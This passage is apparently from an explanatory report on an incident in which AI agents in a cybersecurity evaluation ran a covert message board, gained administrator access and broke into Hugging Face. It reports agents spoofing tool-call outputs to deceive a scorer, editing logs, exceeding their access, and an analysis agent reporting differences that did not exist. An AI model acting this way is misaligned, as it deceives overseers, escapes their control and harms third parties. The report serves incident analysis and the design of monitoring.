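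At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the agent had tampered with the command or its recorded output. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents spoofed calls to deceive an automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would read the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but can't rule out better-hidden cases.

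Agents also edited log files inside their own containers. These edits didn't affect the transcripts that METR read, because a separate mechanism wrote the transcripts. The transcripts could still contain false tool results, and detecting those requires a second record, such as the payment server's ledger.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use, while METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. METR's account is more specific, with a count and examples, so a company planning its own monitoring should assume that agents can falsify tool results.

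METR could not fully verify the board either, because agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the messages in a way that mattered, but can't rule it out. Regular hashes of the board, sent to a system outside the agents' reach, would have helped settle this. METR also doesn't know why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

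METR had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which created another uncertainty. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account.

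### How long detection took

OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using an internal package server as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | A second alert leads to the discovery that agents have gained administrator access to the server. OpenAI takes it offline. |
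| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion. |

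The alert on 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The alert concerned separate activity, so it didn't directly detect the attack on Hugging Face. Comparing the two companies' records revealed the connection. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

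Missing records don't explain the whole delay. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this judgement after learning what the attack looked like. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders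 let the run continue.

The invoice company can test its response on the copy of the assistant. It can plant a request for early payment in the test inbox without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long it takes someone to stop the payments.
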